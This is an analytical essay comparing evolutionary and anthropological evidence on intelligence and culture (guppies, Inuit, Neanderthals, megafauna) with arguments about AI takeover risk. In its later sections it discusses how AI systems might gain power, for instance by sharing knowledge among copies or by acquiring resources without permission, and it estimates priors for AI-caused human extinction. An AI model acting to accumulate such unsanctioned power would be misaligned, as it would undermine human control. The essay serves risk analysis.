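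Two other experiments suggest that the trade-off also works in reverse, with selection for other traits reducing learning ability. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15% shorter, and that young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% less well. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (Kolss and Kawecki, 2008) found that flies that had adapted to poor food had become worse at learning.

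These drawbacks would explain why flies' learning could improve so much in 15 generations. If better learning had been useful and had no drawbacks, natural selection would already have produced it. But the drawbacks vary between species. *What are the costs of learning* reports that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long and produced as many young as other wasps. Their learning declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, so fast learning probably had a small drawback.

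Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, selected for brain size instead of learning. They could measure a guppy's brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair breed, killed the parents, and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. They repeated this in three stocks to make sure that any difference between the large-brained and small-brained fish wasn't an accident of one stock. After two generations, the two groups differed in brain size by 9%.

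The large-brained females did better on a learning task. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues later found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female (*A larger brain confers a benefit*, 2014). But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring, according to Bushwick in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

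The guppies lived in tanks with regular meals and no predators. Having fewer offspring is a real loss of fitness there, but a clever fish in a tank has little chance to make up for it. The experiments on flies and guppies therefore show that intelligence has drawbacks more clearly than they show whether its benefits outweigh those drawbacks in the wild.

### Pheasants released into the wild

Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, measured pheasants' learning in captivity and their survival in the wild. They raised chicks from hatching and trained them to peck through tissue paper for mealworms. One year, the worms were always in the wells farthest from the door. The next year, another set of chicks had to choose wells with blue borders over wells with green ones. Once the birds had practised, the researchers moved the worms to the other wells, so the birds had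 to reverse what they had learned.

At ten weeks old, the birds moved to a large open-topped pen with food. They could leave it for the surrounding country, where there were foxes. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, those that had been slow to reverse were more likely to be alive at four months old. These birds had also explored less at five weeks old, so they may have taken fewer risks and stayed nearer the pen, where they were safer from foxes.

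The results for learning the first rule were different. Fast learners survived better among heavy birds, but slow learners survived better among light birds. The study therefore suggests that whether fast learning helps a bird survive depends on what the bird learns and on its condition, not that slow learners live longer in general.

The measure of speed also has a weakness. Madden and colleagues subtracted each bird's score on its first 15 choices from its score on its last 15. A bird that improved from 50% to 80% correct therefore counted as faster than one that improved from 80% to 95%, although the second bird made fewer mistakes throughout. In the reversal test, a bird that had learned the old rule well would start with a low score and have more room to improve.

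Madden and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of this kind find that better performers survive or reproduce better. For example, male striped mice that escaped quickly from mazes were more likely to survive to the breeding season, and female Australian magpies that scored well on four tests had more reproductive success. But *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild pied babblers, found that birds with lower scores raised more young. Like a strong bite, cleverness seems to help individuals leave more descendants in some species and places but not in others.

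### Is anyone measuring intelligence?

The case for a benefit depends heavily on brain size, which researchers can measure much more reliably than they can interpret. In Sol and colleagues' data, 93% of the variation in relative brain size was between species rather than within them, so the measurements are consistent, but relative brain size may still not measure intelligence.

Researchers don't agree on which measure of brain size to use. Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that primates' performance on cognitive tests correlated more closely with overall brain size than with brain size relative to body weight. But in a study by Sol and colleagues, relative brain size predicted which mammals survived in new places, and overall brain size did not. Differences between orders may explain the mismatch, since a cow's brain is far heavier than a rat's but cows are not obviously more intelligent.

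A larger brain doesn't improve every kind of learning either. By the fifth generation, the large-brained and small-brained guppies differed by 15% in relative brain size and 12% in the number of neurons. Yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found that both used the same strategies in a test where the rewarded option kept changing.

The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that nobody had demonstrated any difference in general intellect among vertebrates other than humans. If a rat learns to press a blue lever for food and a goldfish doesn't, the goldfish may be less intelligent, but it may also be less hungry, see the lever poorly or find pressing difficult. Macphail thought researchers should assume that the two species are equally intelligent until experiments rule out all the other explanations. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

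If Macphail was right, chimpanzees and mice don't differ in intelligence, so we can't learn what intelligence does by comparing them. The benefits of larger brains would have to come from something else, such as better senses or finer control of movement.

One reply is that his standard is nearly impossible to meet. Researchers can always imagine another reason why an animal failed, so no number of experiments would count as proof. It is more reasonable to vary the tasks and see whether the same species keep doing well. A goldfish's trouble with levers shouldn't affect how it does in a maze. In 2006, Deaner and colleagues combined many studies of primates and found that some kinds did consistently better than others across different sorts of task, which is hard to explain by unrelated problems with individual tasks.

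Breeding experiments offer another reply, because animals of one species have nearly the same bodies and upbringing. But their results are still open to doubt. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defends the results of a guppy experiment against Healy and Rowe, two biologists who disputed that the large-brained fish were better learners.

Later researchers looked for a general factor, often called *g*, in animals. In people, one factor explains about 40% of the variation in performance across mental tests. Studies of animals have reported between 30% and 60%. Burkart and colleagues reviewed this work in 2017 and concluded that the evidence was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still had to show that the factor measured intelligence.

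The factor has simpler explanations. Tests that seem varied to a person may all depend on one basic skill, such as linking a cue with a reward. Animals that form such links quickly would do well on every test without being able to reason or plan. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that this kind of learning may matter more for other animals' scores than for people's, while people may work out the rule behind a task.

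The general factor, *g*, also differs from the breadth of ability that matters for the comparison with AI. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population, not any one member. If all the pupils in a school were as good as each other at mathematics, music and carpentry, there would be no differences for a common factor to explain, even if every pupil were very versatile. A general factor within a species doesn't refute Macphail either, since some mice could be better than other mice at everything without mice being cleverer than goldfish.

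Macphail's claim that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent looks unlikely given the primate results, but he was right that comparisons between distantly related species are unreliable. A weak relationship between brain size and success could mean that intelligence matters little, or that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. Random error in a measure usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the benefit of intelligence could be larger than the measured benefit of brain size.

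### An ordinary trait or a threshold?

On one reading of this evidence, intelligence is an ordinary trait that helps in some conditions, but uses energy, reduces the number of offspring, and can do more harm than good. The flies, guppies and pheasants fit this reading well, as do habitats where birds with large and small brains live side by side. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse do not have particularly large brains, even though they live all year in places with harsh, changeable weather, where large brains ought to help.

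Humans are hard to explain on the ordinary reading. A human brain is roughly three times the size expected for a primate of our weight. Extending Sol and colleagues' trend to a brain that much larger than expected would raise a mammal's chance of settling in a new place from 77% to roughly 90–97%. That would make humans very good invaders, but it doesn't come close to explaining why they control the fate of gorillas. The comparison is a little unfair because a chance of settling can't exceed 100%, so it could never show dominance. Still, people who favour the ordinary reading need some other explanation for human dominance.

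On the other reading, intelligence gives a species power over others only above a threshold that no other living animal has reached. Such a threshold doesn't require a sudden change in the brain. Suppose each useful invention leads, on average, to *R* further inventions, because one tool helps make another. If *R* is below 1, a single invention eventually leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

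inventions, including itself. Raising *R* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total from 1.25 to about 1.4, which an ecologist would hardly notice. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from 5 to 10. Once *R* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. A steady increase in ability could therefore have small effects for a long time and then enormous ones.

This shows that a threshold is possible, but not that one exists. Both readings predict modest benefits and significant disadvantages for flies, guppies and pheasants, so evidence from these animals can't settle which reading is right. The threshold hypothesis also seems ad hoc, because the only species above the threshold is the one it was meant to explain. To make it testable, supporters would have to say in advance where the threshold is, or at least what else should change when a species crosses it.

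Extinct relatives of humans are the most useful evidence because their brain sizes cover much of the range between a chimpanzee's and ours. If intelligence is an ordinary trait, their effect on other species should have grown roughly in step with their brain size. If there is a threshold, their effect should have stayed small until they reached it and then risen steeply.

Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, studied fossil carnivores from the past four million years. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The extinction rate of large carnivores rose as hominin brains grew. It also followed changes in vegetation, but not in climate. If hominins caused the extinctions, perhaps by stealing kills, they were affecting other species long before their brains reached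 modern size. That would favour a gradual effect of intelligence, or a threshold well below the modern human level.

However, hominin brains grew over most of this period, so their size would correlate with almost anything that increased over time. A stronger test would compare regions that hominins reached at different dates and with different brain sizes. If large carnivores began to disappear soon after each arrival, and faster where the newcomers had larger brains, vegetation would be a less likely explanation. If the carnivores disappeared only after a particular change in the newcomers, that would support a threshold and suggest what it was.

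Experiments on living animals could provide more limited evidence. Researchers could breed guppies with small, medium and large brains, release them in streams with predators, and test whether each increase in brain size improves survival by the same amount. Equal or shrinking gains would suggest that brain size acts like an ordinary trait over that range. Growing gains would make a threshold more plausible, although a guppy's brain may be too far below it for any breeding programme to produce such gains.

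*Homo sapiens* had a large brain long before its niche widened, which counts against a threshold in brain size alone. If our species did cross a threshold when its niche widened, shared culture is the main candidate for the cause.

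## Was individual intelligence the source of the human advantage?

Individual intelligence was probably necessary for the human advantage, but it doesn't explain it on its own. People also relied on knowledge accumulated by earlier generations, most of which nobody could have worked out in a lifetime. AI Impacts lists culture as a counterargument to the second species argument. If culture accounts for most of the human advantage, a machine could be cleverer than any person and still lack what made people powerful.

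### The cognitive niche

In 1987, the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans live in a *cognitive niche*. Pinker's argument about lifetimes and generations builds on theirs. He explains that the niche is the opportunity to get around other organisms' defences by reasoning, as the armadillo hunters did. This opportunity exists in any habitat, so the niche isn't a particular kind of habitat or range of temperatures.

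Reasoning is only part of the account. Pinker lists three traits that are unusually developed in humans: technical know-how, cooperation with non-relatives, and grammatical language. Each makes the others more useful. A woman who discovers how to remove the poison from a root can tell her neighbour in return for help with her children, without losing the knowledge herself. Grammar lets her explain the discovery even if nobody has described anything like it. With about ten choices for each word, a speaker can produce 10²⁰ different 20-word sentences.

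Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so Pinker also has to explain why our ancestors evolved them and other animals didn't. He suggests that our ancestors already had traits that made extra intelligence more useful. Their hands could grip, and walking upright left those hands free to make and carry tools. A dolphin couldn't build a better trap even if it imagined one. Our ancestors also ate meat, which fed the brain and gave an advantage to hunters who could outwit prey. And they lived in groups, where one individual's skill could spread to others.

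### Starving among seals

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that this account gives individual reasoning too much credit. They agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and understanding causes, but they think nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats people occupy. In their view, people survive by copying methods their ancestors improved gradually, often without knowing why the methods work.

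The main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, where winter months average −25 to −35°C. The Inuit wore several layers of caribou skin, sewn with needles that made holes smaller than the thread. They built snow houses, which stone lamps burning seal fat could heat to 10 to 20°C. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, smell the hole to check that it was still in use, and probe its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he hung a bit of down over the opening and stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved and he could strike.

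The British explorer Sir John Franklin took two ships into this region in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. He had a carefully chosen crew, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men set out on foot. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd's Leakey Foundation essay *Culture*. Yet the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and the Central Inuit had raised families in the region for at least 700 years.

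The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, the Inuit who lived there, and they taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage. Franklin's men were presumably no less intelligent and had about two years to learn, so Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone was not enough.

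The two expeditions also differed in size. Amundsen's ship carried seven people, while Franklin had well over a hundred to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, so even skilled hunters might have struggled to keep his crew alive. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men. The Australian explorers Burke and Wills are a better example in this respect, because their party had only three men when they starved. They ate the seeds of a plant called nardoo, which are poisonous and hard to digest unless prepared properly. The local Yantruwanta knew how to do this, and the third man, King, recovered after they took him in.

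The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are even stronger evidence, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered these tools and knew they needed them, but their small community couldn't reinvent them. For about 40 years they had no way to hunt caribou, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, and the Polar Inuit started using them again at once.

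### Why copying isn't enough

Boyd and colleagues argue that culture would leave a population no better off if its only benefit were that copying takes less effort than discovery. Suppose the right way to hunt yields 10 units of food and working it out uses up 3, so a person who learns alone gains 7. The first imitator copies somebody who has worked it out and gains the full 10. Imitators therefore leave more children, and the tendency to imitate spreads.

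As imitators become common, more of them copy other imitators. Some of what they copy is out of date, because the prey or the weather has changed since anyone checked. If an outdated method is worth nothing, imitation stops spreading when imitators are right only 70% of the time. They then gain 7 on average, the same as everyone else and the same as people gained before anyone imitated.

Culture raises average fitness only if it helps people produce better knowledge. One way is for people to work things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can also start from a good design and improve it, so their children begin with the improved version. And they can combine one successful hunter's bow with another's stringing, even without knowing why either works. Small improvements are much easier to find than large ones. If a bow is close to the best design,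 nearly half of tiny random changes will make it better, but most large ones will make it worse.

The keel of the West Greenland kayak developed in this way. Hunters couldn't fire guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course while they aimed. In 1824, a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to his stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway. They were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to steady the boat. Another 50 years of small changes led to the modern keel. Reimer was reasoning toward a goal, as Pinker would expect, but his design worked only after other hunters had copied it imperfectly.

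The two accounts disagree most clearly about whether people understand their own methods. Pregnant women in Fiji share taboos against eating several kinds of fish that can contain dangerous toxins, but they give quite different reasons for the taboos. In experiments, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy every step, even the plainly unnecessary ones, which chimpanzees mostly skip.

The chimpanzees look cleverer in this test, but the children's habit is safer when a method is hard to understand. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by soaking it for a long time and toasting it. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still cause serious harm over time, so a sensible cook who stopped soaking the root once it no longer tasted bitter could slowly poison her family.

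### Culture needs capable minds

Culture can accumulate only among animals that can learn it and improve it. Boyd and colleagues accept this and note that nobody has managed to raise a chimpanzee to live as a human does. Amundsen needed a human brain to learn in two winters what the Inuit had developed over centuries. *The human life history* also gives individual intelligence a central role, since people have to invent practices, choose between them and teach them. It adds that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce better methods than any single genius could.

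Culture made an enormous difference between Franklin and Amundsen, whose intelligence was about the same. The brain also makes an enormous difference, as when a child and a chimpanzee are raised in the same house and offered about the same culture. If success depends on intelligence multiplied by accumulated knowledge, neither can be said to have contributed more, just as a field's area can't be credited more to its length or its width. We can still ask how much an increase in intelligence would help, but the answer depends on how much knowledge has accumulated.

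Culture may also have helped produce human intelligence. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that early hunter-gatherers first began to live with people who weren't relatives and to move often between camps. This made abilities such as accurate copying and teaching more useful, and natural selection then favoured them. The proposal is plausible but far from established. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of explanations of human evolution, lists the cultural niche as one hypothesis among several.

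### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, so comparing them with modern humans is a way to separate the effects of brain size from those of culture. They disappeared by about 38,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread from Africa into their range. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* that the two groups exploited similar niches, so it is reasonable to suspect that they competed.

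Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, investigated whether a cultural difference could have been enough. They started from the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of two species that compete for the same resources. In simplified form, the number of modern humans, *N*, changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*[1 − (*N* + *bM*)/*K*(*z*)]

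where *M* is the number of Neanderthals, *r* is the humans' growth rate when food is plentiful, and *b* is how much one Neanderthal reduces the humans' resources compared with one more human. *K* is the number of humans the land can support. In the usual model *K* is fixed, but here it rises with the group's level of culture, *z*. Culture in turn grows with the population, since more people can invent and remember more, and fades if too few people maintain it. Neanderthals have equations of the same form.

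Suppose both groups eat exactly the same food, so *b* is 1, and the land can support either 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,200 modern humans, who have better tools. A population of 1,000 Neanderthals is steady. If a few modern humans arrive, their numbers can still grow because the total is below 1,200. Their growth keeps the total above 1,000, so the Neanderthals decline until only modern humans are left. The Neanderthals lose because they have worse tools, even if their minds are just as good.

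A very small group of newcomers may lose its skills before it can grow, as the Polar Inuit lost theirs, and then it has no advantage. The invaders therefore have to exceed a minimum number. According to Popular Archaeology, that number falls as their cultural lead grows. A growing population can also support a more advanced culture, which helps it grow further. Feldman told Stanford News (2016) that the humans' advantage therefore need not have come from a genetic change in the brain.

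The model shows that a cultural difference could have eliminated the Neanderthals, but so could a difference in ability. Gilpin and colleagues also considered a version in which one group was better at learning. We therefore can't infer from the Neanderthals' disappearance whether the two groups differed in mental ability or in what they knew.

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, then showed that neither difference is necessary. Their model starts with bands of Neanderthals in Europe and the Levant and bands of modern humans in Africa, and neither group has an advantage. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives and competes for the empty territory on equal terms. The two groups don't interbreed.

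Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands and an African band arrives once every ten steps, the rate in the main simulations. Each arrival has about a 1 in 100 chance of getting the empty place. If it does, its descendants have about a 1 in 100 chance of eventually filling Europe. A band whose descendants will take over therefore settles about once in 100,000 steps. Almost all the others fail to settle or eventually die out, but new ones keep coming. If bands migrate only from Africa to Europe, modern humans are certain to replace the Neanderthals in the end, because Neanderthals can't come back once their last band has gone.

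Kolodny and Feldman also tested whether chance could account for the timing in the archaeological record, in which the two groups overlapped for perhaps 12,000 years. They ran 500 simulations for each population size. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, an overlap that short would be implausible only if territories changed hands less than about once every 500 years. If some bands also moved from Europe to Africa, Neanderthals could have replaced modern humans, but the larger African population made this unlikely. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, and equal numbers moving each way, Neanderthals took over only about 10% of the time.

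Chance can also outweigh a real advantage in a small population. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that an advantage of 0.01% would have made little difference, and that even a 1% advantage might not have mattered much where only hundreds or thousands of people met. So modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals even if the Neanderthals were slightly better equipped.

The archaeological evidence gives some reason to doubt that modern humans had a large cultural lead. In the Levant, Neanderthals and modern humans left indistinguishable tools in the period before the replacement. The full range of later tools and art didn't reach Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years after the Neanderthals had gone. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that meeting another group and moving to new places may have caused the burst of innovation in Europe. They claim only that the replacement doesn't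 show that the two groups were unequal.

Their result depends heavily on who migrated. If better tools helped modern humans build up a large population in Africa and travel north, the migration rate already includes the effect of a cultural advantage. Evidence from the overlap could help to show whether modern humans had a strong advantage. If they became common in Europe and then declined sharply before their final expansion, a strong advantage would be hard to believe.

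Other models work without a steady supply of rival bands. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, found that the Neanderthals' small numbers alone might explain their extinction, even if they faced no competition and matched modern humans in every mental and cultural trait. (An Allee effect is a disadvantage of small populations, such as difficulty finding a mate.) *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how repeated small arrivals of modern humans could have absorbed a much smaller Neanderthal population through interbreeding. Because several explanations could each be enough, the Neanderthals' disappearance is poor evidence for either the cognitive or the cultural account.

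### Large animals and adult prey

Chance is a much less likely explanation for what humans did to other large mammals. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (Smith et al., 2018) examined extinctions over the past 125,000 years. Large species died out far more often than small ones on every continent, and the bias was stronger than at any other time in 65 million years. In North America, the average weight of a mammal species fell from about 98 kilograms to about 8. The bias was already present in the oldest period studied, well before the human niche widened. If hominins caused it from the start, they could do great damage without the full range of later culture.

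Humans also tend to kill adult prey, whereas other predators more often take the young. Darimont and colleagues (2015), in *The unique ecology of human predators*, compared more than 2,000 estimates of the share of a population that predators take each year, and found that humans killed adult prey at up to 14 times the rate of other predators. Losing adults usually harms a population more than losing young. Most young fish, for example, die before they can breed anyway, whereas an adult may spawn for years.

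The figures from Darimont and colleagues describe recent hunting and fishing, so they fit the cultural account well. A trawler needs engines, refrigeration and distant buyers, none of which its crew created. The crew may be no cleverer than people who fished from canoes 5,000 years ago. The older extinctions are harder to attribute to either culture or individual intelligence, because hunters with spears relied on inherited methods as well as their own plans.

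### One clever system or many that share

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses the cultural account to question the argument that superhuman AI would overpower people. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence, accumulated over thousands of years, and from systems such as banking and the internet that let strangers work together.

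Grace infers that a machine somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to do as much as a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the exceptionally intelligent mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She adds that even within one society, intelligence seems to bring only moderate rewards. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ.

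The income figures are weak evidence about machines, because people differ from each other in ability far less than a person and a very capable machine might. Grace's point about the Manhattan Project is stronger, but it applies only to one system working alone. She accepts that a group of AI systems could be more capable than a large number of people. She also guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. If so, it might compete better than the argument from individual intelligence implies.

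An AI system trained on human writing therefore starts much closer to Bob than to Alice. How close depends on what the writing leaves out. Franklin's ships carried a large library, but it didn't teach his men how to live as the Netsilik did. Grace points out that people also learn by copying habits, and that a factory embodies knowledge its owner may be unable to write down. If people let an AI system work alongside them, it could learn some of this.

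Sharing could matter more than the starting point. Suppose each person who hears of an invention has a 2% chance of adding another to it. If an invention reaches ten people, it leads to 0.2 further inventions on average, and the series soon ends. If it reaches 50, it leads to one on average. Above that threshold, the expected total in the earlier calculation has no limit. A group could cross the threshold by becoming better connected, with no change in anyone's intelligence. Copies of an AI system could do the same by passing every useful result to one another.

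The two accounts therefore imply different precautions. If culture was the main source of the human advantage, people could limit what AI systems accumulate by controlling their memory and the channels between them. If individual reasoning was the main source, a single system that was good enough at finding ways around defences could be dangerous even in isolation, so cutting it off from other systems would help less.

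Grace adds that access to knowledge does not by itself give someone power. Bob can use modern technology because he has money, legal rights and a place in the economy. AI systems usually have none of these, and their owners receive the proceeds of their work. She expects most of what these systems discover to be sold, so people would benefit from it too. This argument is weaker if the systems can keep their discoveries to themselves or obtain resources without permission.

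*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length a passage in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that natural selection was not mainly favouring technology, science or the accumulation of culture in chimpanzees. Their success depended largely on other abilities, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Christiano is responding to the argument that AI might make a sudden leap in power with little warning, as humans seem to have done. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans have science and cities, so it seems that a modest increase in intelligence brought an enormous increase in power.

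In the same way, a runner who has never swum may improve far more in her first month of swimming lessons than a competitive swimmer would in a month. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they should find most simple improvements early and make steadier progress. On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is not good evidence of a threshold in intelligence, because it could instead reflect a change in what selection favoured.

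Christiano's argument depends on developers not overlooking such changes. Someone replying to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a forum post about his claim, thinks it likely that simple changes did turn an ape into an animal with culture, and asks whether people would fail to find the equivalent for AI. One possible equivalent is an efficient way for a deployed system to add what it learns to its weights and pass it to every other copy. Developers know that systems usually can't do this and have a commercial reason to fix it, so they are unlikely to overlook it, though they could still be surprised by how much difference it makes.

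## How much does the comparison change an estimate of AI risk?

Comparing AI with other species could lead a forecaster to put the risk of human extinction near 50% or below 1%, depending on which species she thinks AI resembles. About half the species of very large land animals died out after humans reached them. By contrast, each kind of predatory mammal that people introduce to an island raises a given bird species' risk of dying out there by only about 0.6 percentage points. Both figures appear in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), which turns such comparisons into probabilities. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AI.

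### From extinct animals to a probability

Freitas-Groff wanted a *prior*, a starting estimate that a forecaster can adjust for whatever else she knows about AI. He asked how likely superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction, and how large a share it would come to control of the resources available to people. For extinction, his reference classes included known threats such as asteroids, past inventions that might have seemed dangerous, defective products, and accidents with existing AI. He gave the most weight to the arrival of "relatively superintelligent" species.

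That class contains humans, the other great apes, the other primates, and mammals that people have introduced to new places. Introduced mammals may be no cleverer than the native animals, but they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem.

He started with the megafauna, the largest land animals. Half of the species and 67% of the genera died out shortly after humans arrived, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. Another source gives a loss of 34% for large and medium-sized mammals together.

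But humans may be exceptional. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other ape has caused an extinction. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so he divided 50% by eight. The result, 6.25%, is the average share of megafauna that a great ape species has wiped out if the other seven have wiped out none. Dividing by about 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%.

He then averaged these and similar figures, including those for introduced mammals, in two ways. A few high rates can dominate the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which he calculated from odds, gives low rates more influence. For example, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% have an arithmetic mean of 18.8% but a geometric mean of about 4%. His summary table and detailed tables give different results for what should be the same averages.

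| Period after the new species arrives | Arithmetic mean, summary | Arithmetic mean, detailed | Geometric mean, summary | Geometric mean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetime of the species | 8.91% | 11.0% | 1.19% | 1.94% |
| First fifty years | 6.69% | 8.24% | 0.52% | 0.91% |
| First ten years | 1.64% | 1.98% | 0.10% | 0.24% |

The mismatch matters less than the choice of average, since the arithmetic means are roughly 6 to 16 times the geometric ones.

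The choice of reference class matters even more. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean for known threats to humanity is about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the mean for species. Using past inventions gives 3.9%, but this figure comes largely from his starting assumptions, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. If *n* threatening inventions have all proved survivable, his fifty-year formula gives the next one a 1/(2 + 2*n*) chance of causing extinction, which is 5% when *n* is nine.

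The prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He called the exercise rough and did not offer the result as a final estimate. In the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he wrote that his own probabilities were higher than these priors.

### Ten years of what?

The megafauna disappeared over tens of thousands of years, so a forecaster estimating the risk in AI's first ten years has to convert between the two timescales. Freitas-Groff did this in two ways.

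The simpler conversion uses calendar years. If AI changes the world no faster than early humans did, its first decade should resemble theirs. Early humans caused no known extinctions in their first decade, so he multiplied every rate based on humans by zero. He doubted that the true figure was exactly zero, but wanted to allow for the possibility that even a superhuman system would need a long time to persuade or kill large numbers of people. For introduced mammals, he assumed a constant rate of extinctions over 200 years, so about a twentieth of their effect falls in the first ten years.

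The other conversion assumes that a species or an AI system causes extinctions in proportion to how much computing it has done. Freitas-Groff estimated the total computation in all human thought up to the megafauna extinctions by combining past population sizes with estimates of the computation in a human brain from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He then used Cotra's forecasts to estimate a 24.7% chance that AI would match that total within ten years of becoming superhuman, and multiplied the megafauna rates by that figure. For extinctions since 1500, his preferred multiplier was 22.2%. Introduced mammals have done so little computing in 200 years that AI would certainly match them, so he did not reduce their rate.

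| Comparison | Full rate | First ten years, by calendar | First ten years, by computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and megafauna species | 50% | 0 | 12.4% |
| The same, divided by 8 great apes | 6.25% | 0 | 1.5% |
| The same, divided by 450 primates | 0.11% | 0 | 0.03% |
| Introduced predator and island bird | 0.58% | 0.03% | 0.58% |

Humans are about 20 times as dangerous as an introduced predator when danger is measured by computation, but less dangerous when it is measured by calendar years, because a predator such as a cat can start killing birds on the day it arrives.

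Over fifty years, the computation multiplier rises to 100%, while the calendar multiplier for humans stays at zero. The fifty-year average for extinction is about three-quarters of the lifetime average, which is what he would get by giving computation three-quarters of the weight. For control of resources, he describes weighting the two equally. If he did the same for extinction, the fifty-year average in his summary would be about 4.5% instead of 6.7%.

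Neither conversion is very convincing. The problem with converting by computation is that human brains spent most of theirs on seeing, walking and talking, and hunters still had to cross a continent before they could kill the animals on the far side. A system that matched all their thinking in a week would still need time to travel. But a conversion by calendar years leaves out how quickly AI systems can find new methods and copy what they have learned. The best conversion probably lies somewhere between the two.

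### Should anyone divide by eight?

Dividing by eight treats AI as a random draw from the eight great ape species, with a one in eight chance of being like humans and a seven in eight chance of being like gorillas, chimpanzees or orangutans. This assumes that the other apes are as relevant to AI as humans are, which is the point in dispute. If intelligence brings power only above a threshold that humans have crossed, a system more intelligent than humans has presumably crossed it too, and the harmlessness of gorillas gives no reason to expect that system to be harmless.

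Freitas-Groff still had a good reason to include the other apes. A forecaster who looks only at humans because humans caused extinctions has picked her case by its outcome, like someone who judges how dangerous dogs are by studying only those that have bitten people. To leave out the other apes, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on whether they caused extinctions, such as a measured difference in planning or in passing on knowledge.

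The number eight is also somewhat arbitrary. If taxonomists split one orangutan species into two, the estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5.6%, even though nothing about AI had changed. Freitas-Groff repeated the calculation for the same apes and extinctions using genera, dividing the 67% loss by the four genera of great apes, and got 16.8%.

He had no strong view on whether the species estimates were too high or too low, but leaned slightly toward too low because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence. He added that people may get to design AI, which could make the estimates too high.

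Even without the division, the 50% figure would be humanity's chance of extinction only if humans were about as vulnerable as a typical large animal species, since it is the share of those species that died out. People can work out what is killing them and warn others on another continent, which giant sloths couldn't do. Similarly, if half the restaurants in a town close in a year, a chain with branches in forty countries doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of going out of business.

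The megafauna figure is also less reliable than the number of species suggests. All the losses followed the spread of one species, humans, so they are closer to a single observation than to dozens. Climate change may also have caused some of them, in which case the share that humans caused is below 50%.

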